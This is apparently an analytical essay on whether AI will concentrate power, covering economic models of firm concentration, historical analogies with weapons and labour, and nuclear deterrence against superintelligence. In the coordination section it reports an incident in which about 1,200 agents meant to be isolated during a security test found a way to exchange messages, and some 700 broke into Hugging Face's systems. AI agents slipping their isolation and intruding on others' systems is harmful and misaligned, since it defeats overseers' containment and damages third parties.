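Job adverts may also have become a worse measure of AI use. In 2012 a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire people to build it, but by 2024 a small firm could buy a subscription and never post an advert that mentioned AI. If the measure got noisier just as small firms started to use AI, the estimated link would shrink towards zero even if nothing else had changed. The concentration figures also leave out privately owned firms, which include nearly all the small businesses whose adoption is supposed to reduce concentration.

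The early pattern has stronger support. Firooz and colleagues report that Babina and co-authors (2024) found it with a different measure, the share of AI workers at listed firms. Between 2010 and 2018, large firms were more likely to invest in AI and grew more from it, and industries that invested more became more concentrated. But the two studies cover the same years and the same kind of firm, so their samples are not independent. Both findings are also correlations, and a dominant firm that was growing for other reasons would have had more money to spend on AI staff.

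### Whether data keeps large firms ahead

Firms with more customers and machines collect more data, which may make their AI work better. This could keep large firms ahead even after every firm has adopted AI. When Firooz and colleagues had firms in their model combine AI with their own data, concentration still rose and then fell.

But data has little weight in that version. In their formula, the combined input of AI, data and skilled staff depends on data raised to the power 0.09. A firm with ten times a rival's data and the same amount of everything else gets only 23% more of this input. The result therefore does not show what happens in industries where data matters much more, as it may in credit scoring or fraud detection.

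Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), whose work the same paper summarises, found that AI's effect on concentration depends on which part of the technology improves. Cheaper computing, for instance after the launch of Amazon Web Services, helped large firms with a lot of data and raised concentration. A retailer with ten years of tidy sales records would gain in this way. Better processing of raw data, for instance through the transformer (the design behind today's language models), helped small firms that had used less AI and lowered concentration. An example would be a plumber whose records are emails and photographed invoices that a model can now read.

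This finding suggests that the link with concentration may have faded after 2018 mainly because the technology changed, not because more firms used it. If adoption was the cause, concentration should keep falling as AI spreads. But if the type of technology matters more, concentration could rise again after a few years in which computing gets much cheaper while models get no better at reading messy data.

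In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect data to become a bigger advantage when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) do much of a firm's work. The agents would produce training data as they worked, and the firm could copy any improvement to all of them at once, whereas a human employee's experience is much harder to copy. They accept that data used for prediction has diminishing returns, but they think agents could go on learning from amounts of data that would be useless to a person. They have no measurements of this so far.

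### Why firms stop growing

Economists have long asked why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. The usual answer is diseconomies of scale, which Buterin says held back the strongest actors for most of history. People know more than they can put into words, they pass information on slowly, and some avoid work when nobody is watching. Hadfield and Koh argue that these human limits may not apply to AI agents, which can exchange information almost instantly and which developers can, in principle, design not to shirk. Firms could then grow much larger before their size made them less efficient.

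The same reasoning applies to the number of industries a firm can enter. AI agents trained for one kind of work may turn out to be good at another, and managing unrelated businesses may become cheaper. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which, as these costs fall, an economy of many specialised firms changes quite suddenly into one with a few very large firms that operate across all industries.

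Local knowledge is a related protection for small firms. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among many people and that no central office can collect it all. A shopkeeper knows which customers pay late and which street floods. If software at every branch of a chain recorded such details and sent them to head office, she would lose part of that advantage, but probably not all of it, since customers may tell her things they wouldn't tell a chain's software. She could also use AI for the accounts and purchasing that a chain used to do better, which would remove some of the reasons for having a head office.

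Hadfield and Koh also give reasons for doubt. Developers can't be sure what goals their agents are pursuing, and a firm run by thousands of copies of one model could make the same mistake everywhere at once. Agents that shop for consumers might compare more offers than a person would, making sellers compete harder. They add that a large firm may not have market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily hurt consumers.

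### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, put the argument about firm size into a formal model. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Koh also co-wrote the chapter with Hadfield, so this is a development of the same idea more than independent support for it. They distinguish competence, which is how well an agent performs tasks, from coordination, which is how well agents work together as their number grows. In their worked example, a firm with m workers, human or AI, produces an output per worker of

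L · exp(φm/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(c−1)

where L is competence, c is average coordination and φ measures the gains from dividing up the work. These gains rise quickly and then level off. The last factor shrinks as the firm grows, as long as c is below 1. Output per worker is highest at

m = φ/(1−c) − 1

Competence does not appear in this second formula, so for a given level of coordination, a more competent workforce does not change a firm's best size, though it makes the firm more productive at every size. Better coordination raises the best size, slowly at first and then very fast. With φ at 1.75, the value in the paper, the best size is 6 workers when c is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. When c is 1 or above, the best size has no limit.

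Below that point, many firms share a large market, each small compared with the whole, while above it almost all output comes from firms as big as the market. For example, if output grows with the number of AI copies raised to the power 1.2, a firm needs only 6.8 times as many copies to produce ten times as much, and no smaller firm can match its cost per unit. Niche markets can still support small firms because they have too few customers for a firm to benefit from size.

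In *Organizing Intelligence*, anyone can rent the same AI at the same price, but concentration still happens. Size helps a firm with production itself, and that advantage grows as AI improves. This is a serious problem for the argument that equal access to AI keeps ordinary users safe. Firooz and his co-authors also assume equal access, but in their model size mainly helps a firm pay for adoption, and that advantage fades as AI gets cheaper.

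The giant firm makes no excess profit, though, because Imas and colleagues assume that a rival would replace it if it did. A real rival would have to start at the size of the whole market, which few could do. The model therefore explains who would produce the goods but not how much power the producer would have over its customers.

Current AI seems to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents multiplies output by only 1.4 to 1.6, though they note that this leaves out the value of finishing sooner. They also cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed 41% to 87% of their tasks. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another during a security test found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them broke into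 the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown, since the agents were not doing their assigned work. But several hundred agents organised themselves around a common aim, which makes it harder to assume that AI will stay bad at coordination for long.

Below the threshold, human teams can stay competitive with AI for longer than tests of individuals suggest. In the paper's example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores the reverse, and the competence of a worker or team is largely limited by its weaker skill. Each has a competence of 1.8 alone, but together they reach 5. An AI that scores 3 at both tasks would beat either person alone but lose to the pair. A small partnership may therefore be better placed than a freelancer.

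Imas and colleagues expect firms to be smaller for now, and they cite a study in which start-ups built around AI employed 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. The study is weak support because firm size in their model includes copies of AI as well as staff, so Medvi, the telehealth company with two employees, might count as a large firm.

### The market for the models themselves

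Developers face different forces. Korinek and Vipra compare AI developers with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years until one or a few firms took nearly the whole market and earned monopoly profits. They name four forces behind this. Economies of scale and scope are as strong for AI models as they were for platforms. Network effects are much weaker for AI, since a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. User data helps improve a model but is not the main source of its quality. Inertia makes it hard for newcomers to win over rivals' customers in both markets.

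AI is unusual in how fast its fixed cost has grown. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models rose about 3.1-fold a year over 15 years, which compounds to a factor of 30 every three years. Unless revenue grows as fast, the market can support fewer and fewer developers. They considered it unclear whether costs or revenue would grow faster. A developer can also use its own models to speed up its research, so a lead in quality may help it stay ahead.

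Events up to November 2024 pointed the other way. The first draft of their paper, from September 2023, described a market with one developer clearly ahead. Fourteen months later, users comparing answers would prefer the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. This suggests that newcomers can still enter if they spend on Musk's scale. Such entry is good for competition among incumbents but doesn't let a small organisation build a frontier model. Smaller organisations depend more on open-weight models, which limit what the leaders can charge as long as the gap in quality stays small.

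Besides tipping, another risk is vertical integration, in which developers combine with their suppliers or with the firms that sell finished products. Google makes its own AI chips, for example, and both Google and Microsoft have built AI into their office software. A combined firm can shut out its rivals, but it can also lower prices. If a chipmaker and a developer each add 50% to a cost of $100, the customer pays $225, while a combined firm that adds 50% once charges $150.

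Developers can influence who wins in other industries. Korinek and Vipra mention that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. They suggest that rules against discriminating between customers, like those for electricity companies, could prevent this. Forcing developers to share data might also help newcomers, but it would conflict with privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

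The forecast that AI will reduce concentration in other industries depends on how the AI market itself develops. In Firooz and colleagues' model, new developers can enter freely, and each charges 50% more than its costs however many competitors it has. The effective price of AI is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of developers. If that number fell from 16 to 4, the price would double even if costs stayed the same, and the smallest adopters would give up AI first. Real developers would probably also raise their margins if they had fewer rivals.

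### Observations that would tell the models apart

A better test of the adoption model would measure actual use of AI instead of job adverts and would include private firms. Industries passed 15% adoption at different dates, so if the model is right, concentration should have started falling earlier in some than in others. If it started falling everywhere in the same year, whatever the level of adoption, a change in the technology would be the more likely cause, which would support Mihet and co-authors.

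Testing the coordination model requires measurements that hardly anyone collects. Imas and colleagues propose testing how output grows with the number of identical AI copies when each copy gets the same computing power, and tracking firms' AI spending alongside their payroll. If output started to grow faster than the number of copies, and the top firms then gained share in industries where small firms already used AI widely, the adoption model would have left out the more important force.

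Markups are harder to interpret because at least two causes could raise them, the fall in adopters' costs that Firooz and his co-authors describe and the use of pricing software. Firooz and his co-authors cite Adams and co-authors (2026), who found that large firms are more likely to set prices with AI and that markups rise when they do. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Data on costs would help to separate the two causes, since a markup that rises while costs stay the same can't come from cheaper production.

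## Historical comparisons: cheap weapons, mass armies and the need for labour

Economists who model firms measure power by market share, but governments also have soldiers, police and courts. People have long argued about which technologies strengthen governments against their citizens. One explanation for why ordinary people have power is that they can get effective weapons. Another is that rulers need them as soldiers, workers and taxpayers. AI matters to both explanations because it could give ordinary people a powerful tool and also reduce rulers' need for them.

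### Orwell's rule

George Orwell turned the first explanation into a rule in *You and the Atom Bomb*, a magazine column of October 1945. He argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He expected exceptions and added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

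Orwell's main evidence was the musket, which people could make almost anywhere and which, in his view, made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle that followed was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and it was easy to smuggle. Boers, Moroccans and Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, sometimes with success. Later weapons needed heavy industry, and by his count five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. His main question about the atomic bomb was how difficult it was to make.

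The rule combines a claim about poor countries against rich ones with a claim about citizens against their own state, and one can be true without the other. Ethiopian soldiers with rifles defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, but Ethiopia remained an absolute monarchy.

### Rifles, dynamite and aeroplanes

The Kalashnikov rifle, or AK-47, is a fair test of the rule because it entered service after Orwell wrote. It is one of two main cases in *Power to the People*, a 2020 book by the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin that shares its title with Karpathy's essay. The rifle was light, reliable and simple enough for peasants with no military training, as the US Air Force captain Matthew Ormsbee explains in a review of the book. It helped insurgents fight large conventional armies and overthrow governments. A second review, in War on the Rocks, says the rifle made small groups at least equal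 to government forces in close fights. This fits the part of the rule about giving the weak a better chance. But criminal gangs and lone gunmen used the rifle too, and an insurgent victory does not guarantee elections.

Cronin's other case, dynamite, fits badly because it gave small groups the power to frighten a government but did little to help the public govern. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and Cronin (2020) notes in *Technology and Strategic Surprise* that people in Oregon could at one time buy it for 36 cents a pound. Anarchists used it in a wave of attacks that killed or injured thousands of civilians, and assassins killed dozens of presidents, prime ministers and monarchs in those years. When a technology is available to everyone, the few who most want to do harm may gain more from it than the average citizen does.

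Even dynamite did not reach everyone equally. Cronin found that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of an explosives factory. Some of that pattern may simply be because factories, cities and political targets tend to be close together. Open-weight models spread much further, but the chips that run them still come from a few suppliers.

The aeroplane is harder to classify because its cost rose so much. The Wright brothers built theirs in a home workshop, and Cronin puts it among the inventions that civilians developed for less than $1,000 each. Forty years later Orwell listed the bomber as a tyrannical weapon. The basic technology was the same, but the aircraft that decided wars cost far more than people like the Wrights could afford. A small AI model on a laptop and a frontier model in a data centre also share the same basic technology, so whether ordinary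 users benefit depends on the cost of the version needed to win a particular contest. A small model may be enough for a tenant who wants to understand a court form.

### Why Stanley moved from tanks towards muskets

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applied Orwell's distinction to language models in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025). When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it looked to him like a tank, since only a few giant companies had the expertise, data and money to build such a model. By August 2025 he thought the outcome was much less clear and saw reasons to hope that language models would be more like muskets.

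Several developments changed his mind. More companies could build good models, and the models had become more alike. GPT-4 had reportedly cost over $100 million to train, but by late 2024 people could run models as powerful as GPT-4 on consumer laptops, as he reports in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had also trained strong models cheaply, published its methods and let anyone download the models.

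*Open vs. Closed* (2025), a later part of the same series, describes what this kind of access allows. DeepSeek's R1 model avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, but the search company Perplexity had the model's parameters, so it was able to retrain the model to answer questions about them. In Orwell's terms, a subscription is closer to a seat in someone else's tank than to a musket, because the subscriber doesn't have the parameters.

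Part of Stanley's case is out of date. In *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (2025), he argued that pre-training ever larger models had begun to bring sharply diminishing returns, and that a plateau would let small models catch up. The best models seem to have kept improving, judging by the top paid model that Karpathy described in April 2026. Stanley also warned that spending was moving to later stages of training and to the computing a model uses while it answers, and that scale helps companies compete on speed and on how much text a model can handle. His hope for local models doesn't depend entirely on a plateau, since small models may be good enough for many jobs even while the best ones improve.

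People may also choose to rely on a large provider even when, as with the musket, they could own the technology themselves. Stanley gives the example of email. Anyone can run their own email server, and a few people do, but most use Gmail or another large service because it is easier. He still values the option of running your own as an "escape valve". That option probably limits how badly a provider can treat its users, even if few of them leave.

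### Money and reorganisation

Orwell's rule is only about how hard a weapon is to make. The political scientist Michael Horowitz adds the difficulty of using it well. According to his theory, a military innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or if armed forces have to reorganise themselves to use it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and used carrier planes mainly as spotters for the guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

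The financial cost of an innovation and the reorganisation it requires affect different actors. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Horowitz's 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, nuclear weapons widened the gap between major powers and other states because they cost a great deal but require little reorganisation. Suicide bombing needs little money, but a group has to change how it recruits and trains. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while the older Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not. Horowitz used a group's age to measure its flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, argue that size would be a better measure.

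Horowitz's theory supports Karpathy's point that inertia slows large organisations, but an incumbent's slowness may only help another incumbent. The British navy lost its lead to two other large navies. Similarly, every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them well. Orwell classed the rifle as a democratic weapon, but in this case a well-organised state gained most from it.

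Weaker countries seldom copied the aircraft carrier. Most invested in submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten it, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly. Orwell worried that the strong might find a way to counter a cheap weapon, but the weak can also counter expensive weapons cheaply, as individuals already do when they encrypt messages to keep them private.

Horowitz applied his theory to AI in 2018. He argued that if the military uses of AI come mostly from commercial products, they will spread quickly and the leaders will struggle to stay ahead, but if they depend on secret military research or on computing that few can afford, the leaders will keep their advantage for longer. He was writing about states and narrow systems such as image recognition, so his argument applies only loosely to individuals.

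### Which technologies reach individuals

Cronin focuses more directly on individuals. She distinguishes closed innovation, in which governments develop expensive systems in secret, from open innovation, in which companies sell new technology to anyone and hobbyists find unexpected uses for it. She thinks innovation was mainly closed in the 20th century and that the present resembles the late 19th century. According to Ormsbee's summary of her book, the technologies that small groups turn into weapons are accessible, cheap, simple, easy to carry, easy to hide and no longer at the cutting edge.

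Ormsbee objects that dynamite and the AK-47 were lethal from the start, so we can learn little from them about social media or 3D printers. The objection also applies to language models. It is weaker against Cronin's account of how technologies spread than against her account of their harm, because useful tools, like dangerous ones, spread more easily when they are cheap and simple.

The table combines the conditions that Orwell, Horowitz and Cronin suggest and applies them to two ways of using AI.

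| Condition | Chatbot subscription | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| It costs little | Yes, for ordinary use | Yes, if it runs on a computer the user already owns |
| A civilian market drives its development | Yes | Yes |
| People can use it without special training or reorganisation | Mostly | Less so, because setting it up takes some skill |
| Users can keep it and hide what they do with it | No, because the provider can read queries and end access | Yes |
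| An older version is still useful | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| The stronger side has no answer to it | Depends on the contest | Depends on the contest |

A subscription to an AI model meets the conditions for use to spread, but not the most important condition for user control. A downloaded model gives users control, but the best downloadable models may be too large for a home computer and still lag behind the frontier.

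Cronin's condition that a technology should no longer be at the cutting edge matters for AI because some uses may depend on having a model as good as a rival's. An old rifle still fires, and a two-year-old model can still explain a lease. But an old model may be nearly useless for trading shares against a newer one, or for finding software flaws before somebody else does. Her account of open innovation therefore doesn't imply that power will become more equal overall. In 2020 she said that technology companies and authoritarian states were centralising technology and power.

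### Weapons that nobody has to carry

Muskets favour the side with more people because each one needs a person to fire it. Suppose 20,000 rebels face 1,000 soldiers loyal to the ruler, and everyone has the same gun. The rebels have a 20 to 1 advantage. Now suppose both sides fight with autonomous drones that cost $500 each, and the ruler has $50 million while the rebels have $5 million. The ruler can buy 100,000 drones and the rebels 10,000, which gives the ruler a 10 to 1 advantage even though the weapon is cheap and simple.

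Horowitz thought in 2018 that AI could make quantity important again in war, through large numbers of cheap robotic systems that work together. If so, Orwell's rule could fail, because Orwell assumed that more people meant more fighters. Once machines can do the fighting, cheap weapons favour whoever can afford the most of them.

Horowitz also expected such systems to appeal to autocrats because they don't trust their own people, and algorithms would make them less dependent on human soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and the fear that many will refuse has limited what rulers dare to order.

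### Rulers who needed their people

Rulers' dependence on soldiers is part of the second explanation of popular power. In early modern Europe, rulers who needed money and men for war often had to bargain with those who could supply both. Mass armies increased the number of people rulers had to satisfy. In 1918, near the end of a war that had needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Britain extended the vote to almost all men and to many women over 30. Factory workers could also stop production by striking.

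People gain power from being needed only if they can refuse together to work or fight. The Soviet Union under Stalin needed millions of soldiers and workers but gave them no real vote, and it made collective refusal extremely dangerous.

Several writers argue that automation would weaken this source of power even where people are free to organise. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, pointed out in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) that democracy was rare until the last two centuries, so the conditions that supported it may be temporary. If machines did most of the work and the policing, elites would lose less from a strike and have less to fear from a revolt.

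*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and the same would be true of a government that lived on AI revenue. For example, a strike that halves the work people do would cost a state 45% of its revenue if 90% of that revenue depends on their work, but only 5% if 10% does.

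*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this could happen without a coup or a rogue AI system. Firms and government departments would replace people one task at a time because their competitors were doing so, and each change would look reasonable. But people use their wages to fund political campaigns and their votes to regulate firms, so those who lost influence in one area would find it harder to defend themselves in the others.

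The best reply is that rights have often outlasted the need that helped to create them. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and Britain did so in the early 1960s, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. Pensioners do little paid work but are among the most powerful voting groups in many democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. The evidence on other oil states is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in a 2011 study and found no sign that oil and minerals promote dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did start to protect dictators in the 1970s, when governments took over revenue that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy may depend heavily on whether states, a few firms or many shareholders receive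 the income from it.

These examples show that a democracy can survive losing one kind of dependence on its citizens, but they leave open whether it could survive losing every kind at once. Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, build and police. A pensioner's vote also counts partly because human officials and soldiers would resist an attempt to ignore it. For that reason, automated police and armies might threaten popular power more than automated offices would. Governments could choose to keep people in police and military jobs even if machines became better at them.

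So far, employers' need for people has changed much less than in the future these arguments describe. "No Widespread Displacement...", an August 2026 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Economists disagree about how much of such gaps AI explains, because interest rates rose and technology firms cut hiring around the time ChatGPT appeared.

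### How much a few cases can prove

Orwell used a handful of weapons to support his rule, and Horowitz's book and Cronin's each rest on a few main cases. All three writers already knew the outcomes when they chose their cases. Suppose someone searches for a trait that explains why some of five weapons helped ordinary people and others didn't. A trait unrelated to the outcome will still match all five cases by luck about one time in 32. Someone who tries ten unrelated traits, such as price, weight or range, has a 27% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

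Orwell's categories are also flexible. He called the longbow a democratic weapon, but archers needed years of practice, and the armies that made it famous served English kings. His rule is even harder to disprove because it applies only when there is no answer to the weapon. If a cheap weapon fails to help the weak, defenders of the rule can always say there was an answer to it. Horowitz admits a similar danger in arguments about military culture, since it may be impossible to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

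Historical cases are better for disproving general claims and suggesting causes than for estimating probabilities about AI. Dynamite shows that cheap weapons don't always empower the public, and the carrier shows how an inventor can lose its lead through its own habits. Predictions are more useful. Stanley named three things to watch: the cost of training, the quality of models that run on local hardware, and the health of open models. Anyone can check these over the next few years, and the results could prove his hopes wrong.

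## The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Orwell expected the atomic bomb to strengthen the few states that could build it. It did, but it also let states with small arsenals hold off much stronger ones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet have struggled to make it do anything it strongly objects to. If AI works similarly, a person or country with a modest system might be safe from an opponent with a much better one.

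### Why a small arsenal can be enough

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, because the action would probably fail or because the punishment would outweigh the gain. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, so a country needs a second-strike capability, which American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* defines as the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines. Russia and China also have missiles on trucks, and the United States has silos and bombers as well as submarines.

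Suppose a country has 300 warheads and a much stronger rival attacks first. The rival destroys 90% of them and intercepts half of the rest, so 15 hit the rival's cities. Few gains from attacking would justify that loss. The table shows what happens as the first strike improves, if the rival always intercepts half of the surviving warheads and each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

| Destroyed in the first strike | Survivors (average) | Warheads that arrive (average) | Chance that none arrives |
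|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 75 | practically zero |
| 90% | 30 | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 86% |

An attacker that improves from 50% to 90% still has almost no chance of escaping unharmed. More attacking power adds little until the strike is nearly complete, and then it adds a great deal.

Real warheads do not survive or fail independently, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200. Suppose the 300 warheads are on three submarines and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each submarine. On average 1.5 warheads still arrive, as in the table, but about 97% of the time none arrives. About 3% of the time roughly 50 do, and a leader would worry most about this outcome, which the average doesn't show.

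How much worry it takes to prevent an attack can be written as a formula. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a state that gains V if its first strike succeeds, which happens with probability π, and suffers damage D if it fails. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, striking pays on average only if

V > D(1 − π)/π

A gamble with an even chance of success has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than the damage from failure. At a 90% chance, the prize has to be worth only more than a ninth of the damage, and at 97%, about 1/32. Deterrence at those odds depends on the damage being enormous, or on leaders refusing to risk their cities even when the expected value is positive.

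Additional warheads bring diminishing returns to the defender too. In the 1960s, American officials estimated that retaliating with 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 15% of the Soviet Union's population and destroy 59% of its industry, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their planning. Two hundred would kill 21% and destroy 72%. Leitenberg (2026) explains that large cities and infrastructure can't move, so the set of targets stays more or less constant.

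Some strategists reject the idea that an attack has to be nearly complete to be useful. Winter-Levy describes a second school, long reflected in US policy, which sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. On that view, extra attacking power remains useful at every level. Nobody can calculate which losses a country would find unbearable, and the official answer has changed. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, at first wanted to be able to kill 25 to 30% of the Soviet population, and the department later settled on 20 to 25%. Even governments that thought a limited force was enough bought more weapons than they could show they needed. McNamara chose to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large, according to a passage by McGeorge Bundy that Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes.

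### From warheads to AI models

The argument by analogy is that AI also has a capability threshold beyond which further gains would add little power over others, and that anyone whose system reached it would be safe.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the country that builds it first will not "rule the world", because its nuclear-armed rivals could still destroy it. Those rivals' warheads would protect them just as well if they had no AI at all. The argument limits what a country can gain over other nuclear powers by leading in AI, but it does not show that a modest AI system protects anybody.

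AI can protect its owner in the way a small nuclear arsenal does only if three conditions hold. The weaker side must be able to make a credible threat, either to inflict harm or to withhold something valuable. Its means of carrying out that threat must survive an attack. The stronger side must also have no good defence against the threat.

### What a nuclear threat can protect

Nuclear states meet the first condition only when the stakes are high enough. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains the strategist Thomas Schelling's view that an opponent has to understand a threat, believe it and care about what it would destroy. Hardly anyone doubts that Russia would risk nuclear war to prevent its own conquest, so having an economy about 15 times as large gives the United States limited leverage in that case. But the United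 States could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with far better AI to win many such conflicts in third countries. They argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

A stronger state could also avoid the threat by making demands that are each too small to justify a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on how AI might overcome deterrence, describes a leader that builds up its conventional forces, aims propaganda at a rival's elite and extracts one concession after another. The main difficulty, according to the essay, is that nobody can reliably predict which demand will provoke a nuclear response.

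Deterrence also requires that the attacker have something it can't bear to lose. In a comment on the same essay, a reader argued that an AI system might accept losing 99% of its own side, because surviving copies could rebuild the rest. The author replied that leaders might also take more risks with civilians once automation meant they no longer needed them. If so, leaders who no longer depended on their citizens, which Drago and Laine fear for its effects at home, would also be harder to deter from attacking abroad.

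### Could superintelligence defeat a second strike?

There is much more dispute about whether nuclear forces would survive, and whether a rival could block them. Superintelligence usually means a system that outperforms people at every strategically important task. An attacker with one might find and destroy the other side's weapons, cut its leaders off from them, or shoot down anything launched in reply.

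Submarines are the hardest of these targets to find because the ocean is vast and noisy, and seawater blocks most of the signals that work in air. AI could combine faint traces from many sensors, but the other side can respond with decoys and jamming. Trucks that carry missiles are easier to find, though their owners can hide them under netting or drive them faster. Command systems have many backups, and British submarine commanders carry sealed orders in case they lose contact with London. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, consider cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to make a difference and the hardest to assess. They stress that nobody can rehearse the whole attack, so a president would have to trust an untested claim that the system had found every weapon.

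Delaney reaches a similar view about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He thinks even an early ASI would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. The Modern War Institute adds that AI could help the side that is hiding as much as the side that is searching, for example by steering underwater drones that imitate a submarine.

The best opposing argument, made in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), is that a successful first strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles can keep ahead for less money. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the defence has the cost advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware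 about tenfold by the mid-2030s, mostly by automating engineering and paperwork.

His example, though, requires a hundredfold cut in the cost of an interceptor. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and a decoy may cost much less than either. But a country with 15 times its rival's budget could afford to spend more on interception than its rival spends on missiles, and a first strike would leave fewer missiles to intercept. His argument shows how a large lead could matter, but not that a lead of the expected size would be enough.

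The outcome probably depends on whether AI progress produces a military advantage faster than the other side can adapt. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Decoys and netting are much quicker to deploy. A rival would also see an attacker deploying thousands of new satellites or interceptors and would have time to respond, but it might not notice a sudden improvement in software that analyses data the attacker already collects.

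*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to develop its own AI. The paper argues that the United States would probably be unable to disarm China, which has a domestic AI industry. Russia could eventually collapse under economic pressure, as the Soviet Union did, and smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome. On this account, a state has to keep improving its capabilities to stay safe. North Korea has resisted pressure from far richer countries, which counts somewhat against this view, but none of those countries had superintelligence.

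Nuclear states that fear losing their weapons could change their behaviour before anyone has the capability to disarm them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes such states reacting to increasingly ambiguous warnings. Goldstein and Salib think some might let more officers order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. These measures would help preserve the ability to launch a second strike but make accidental war more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects states that are confident in their second-strike capability to be less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation.

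### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They assumed that a lead in AI could be decisive. A state that alone controlled superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with physical strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would stop states from racing. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

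Delaney divides the argument into three claims, using China as the state that fears losing. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

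The theory conflicts with the idea that a modest system is enough. If China trusted its warheads to protect it from an American superintelligence, it would have much less reason to risk war over a data centre. Delaney lists nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt the first claim. If that claim had a 30% chance of being true instead of 70%, the total would fall to about 11%.

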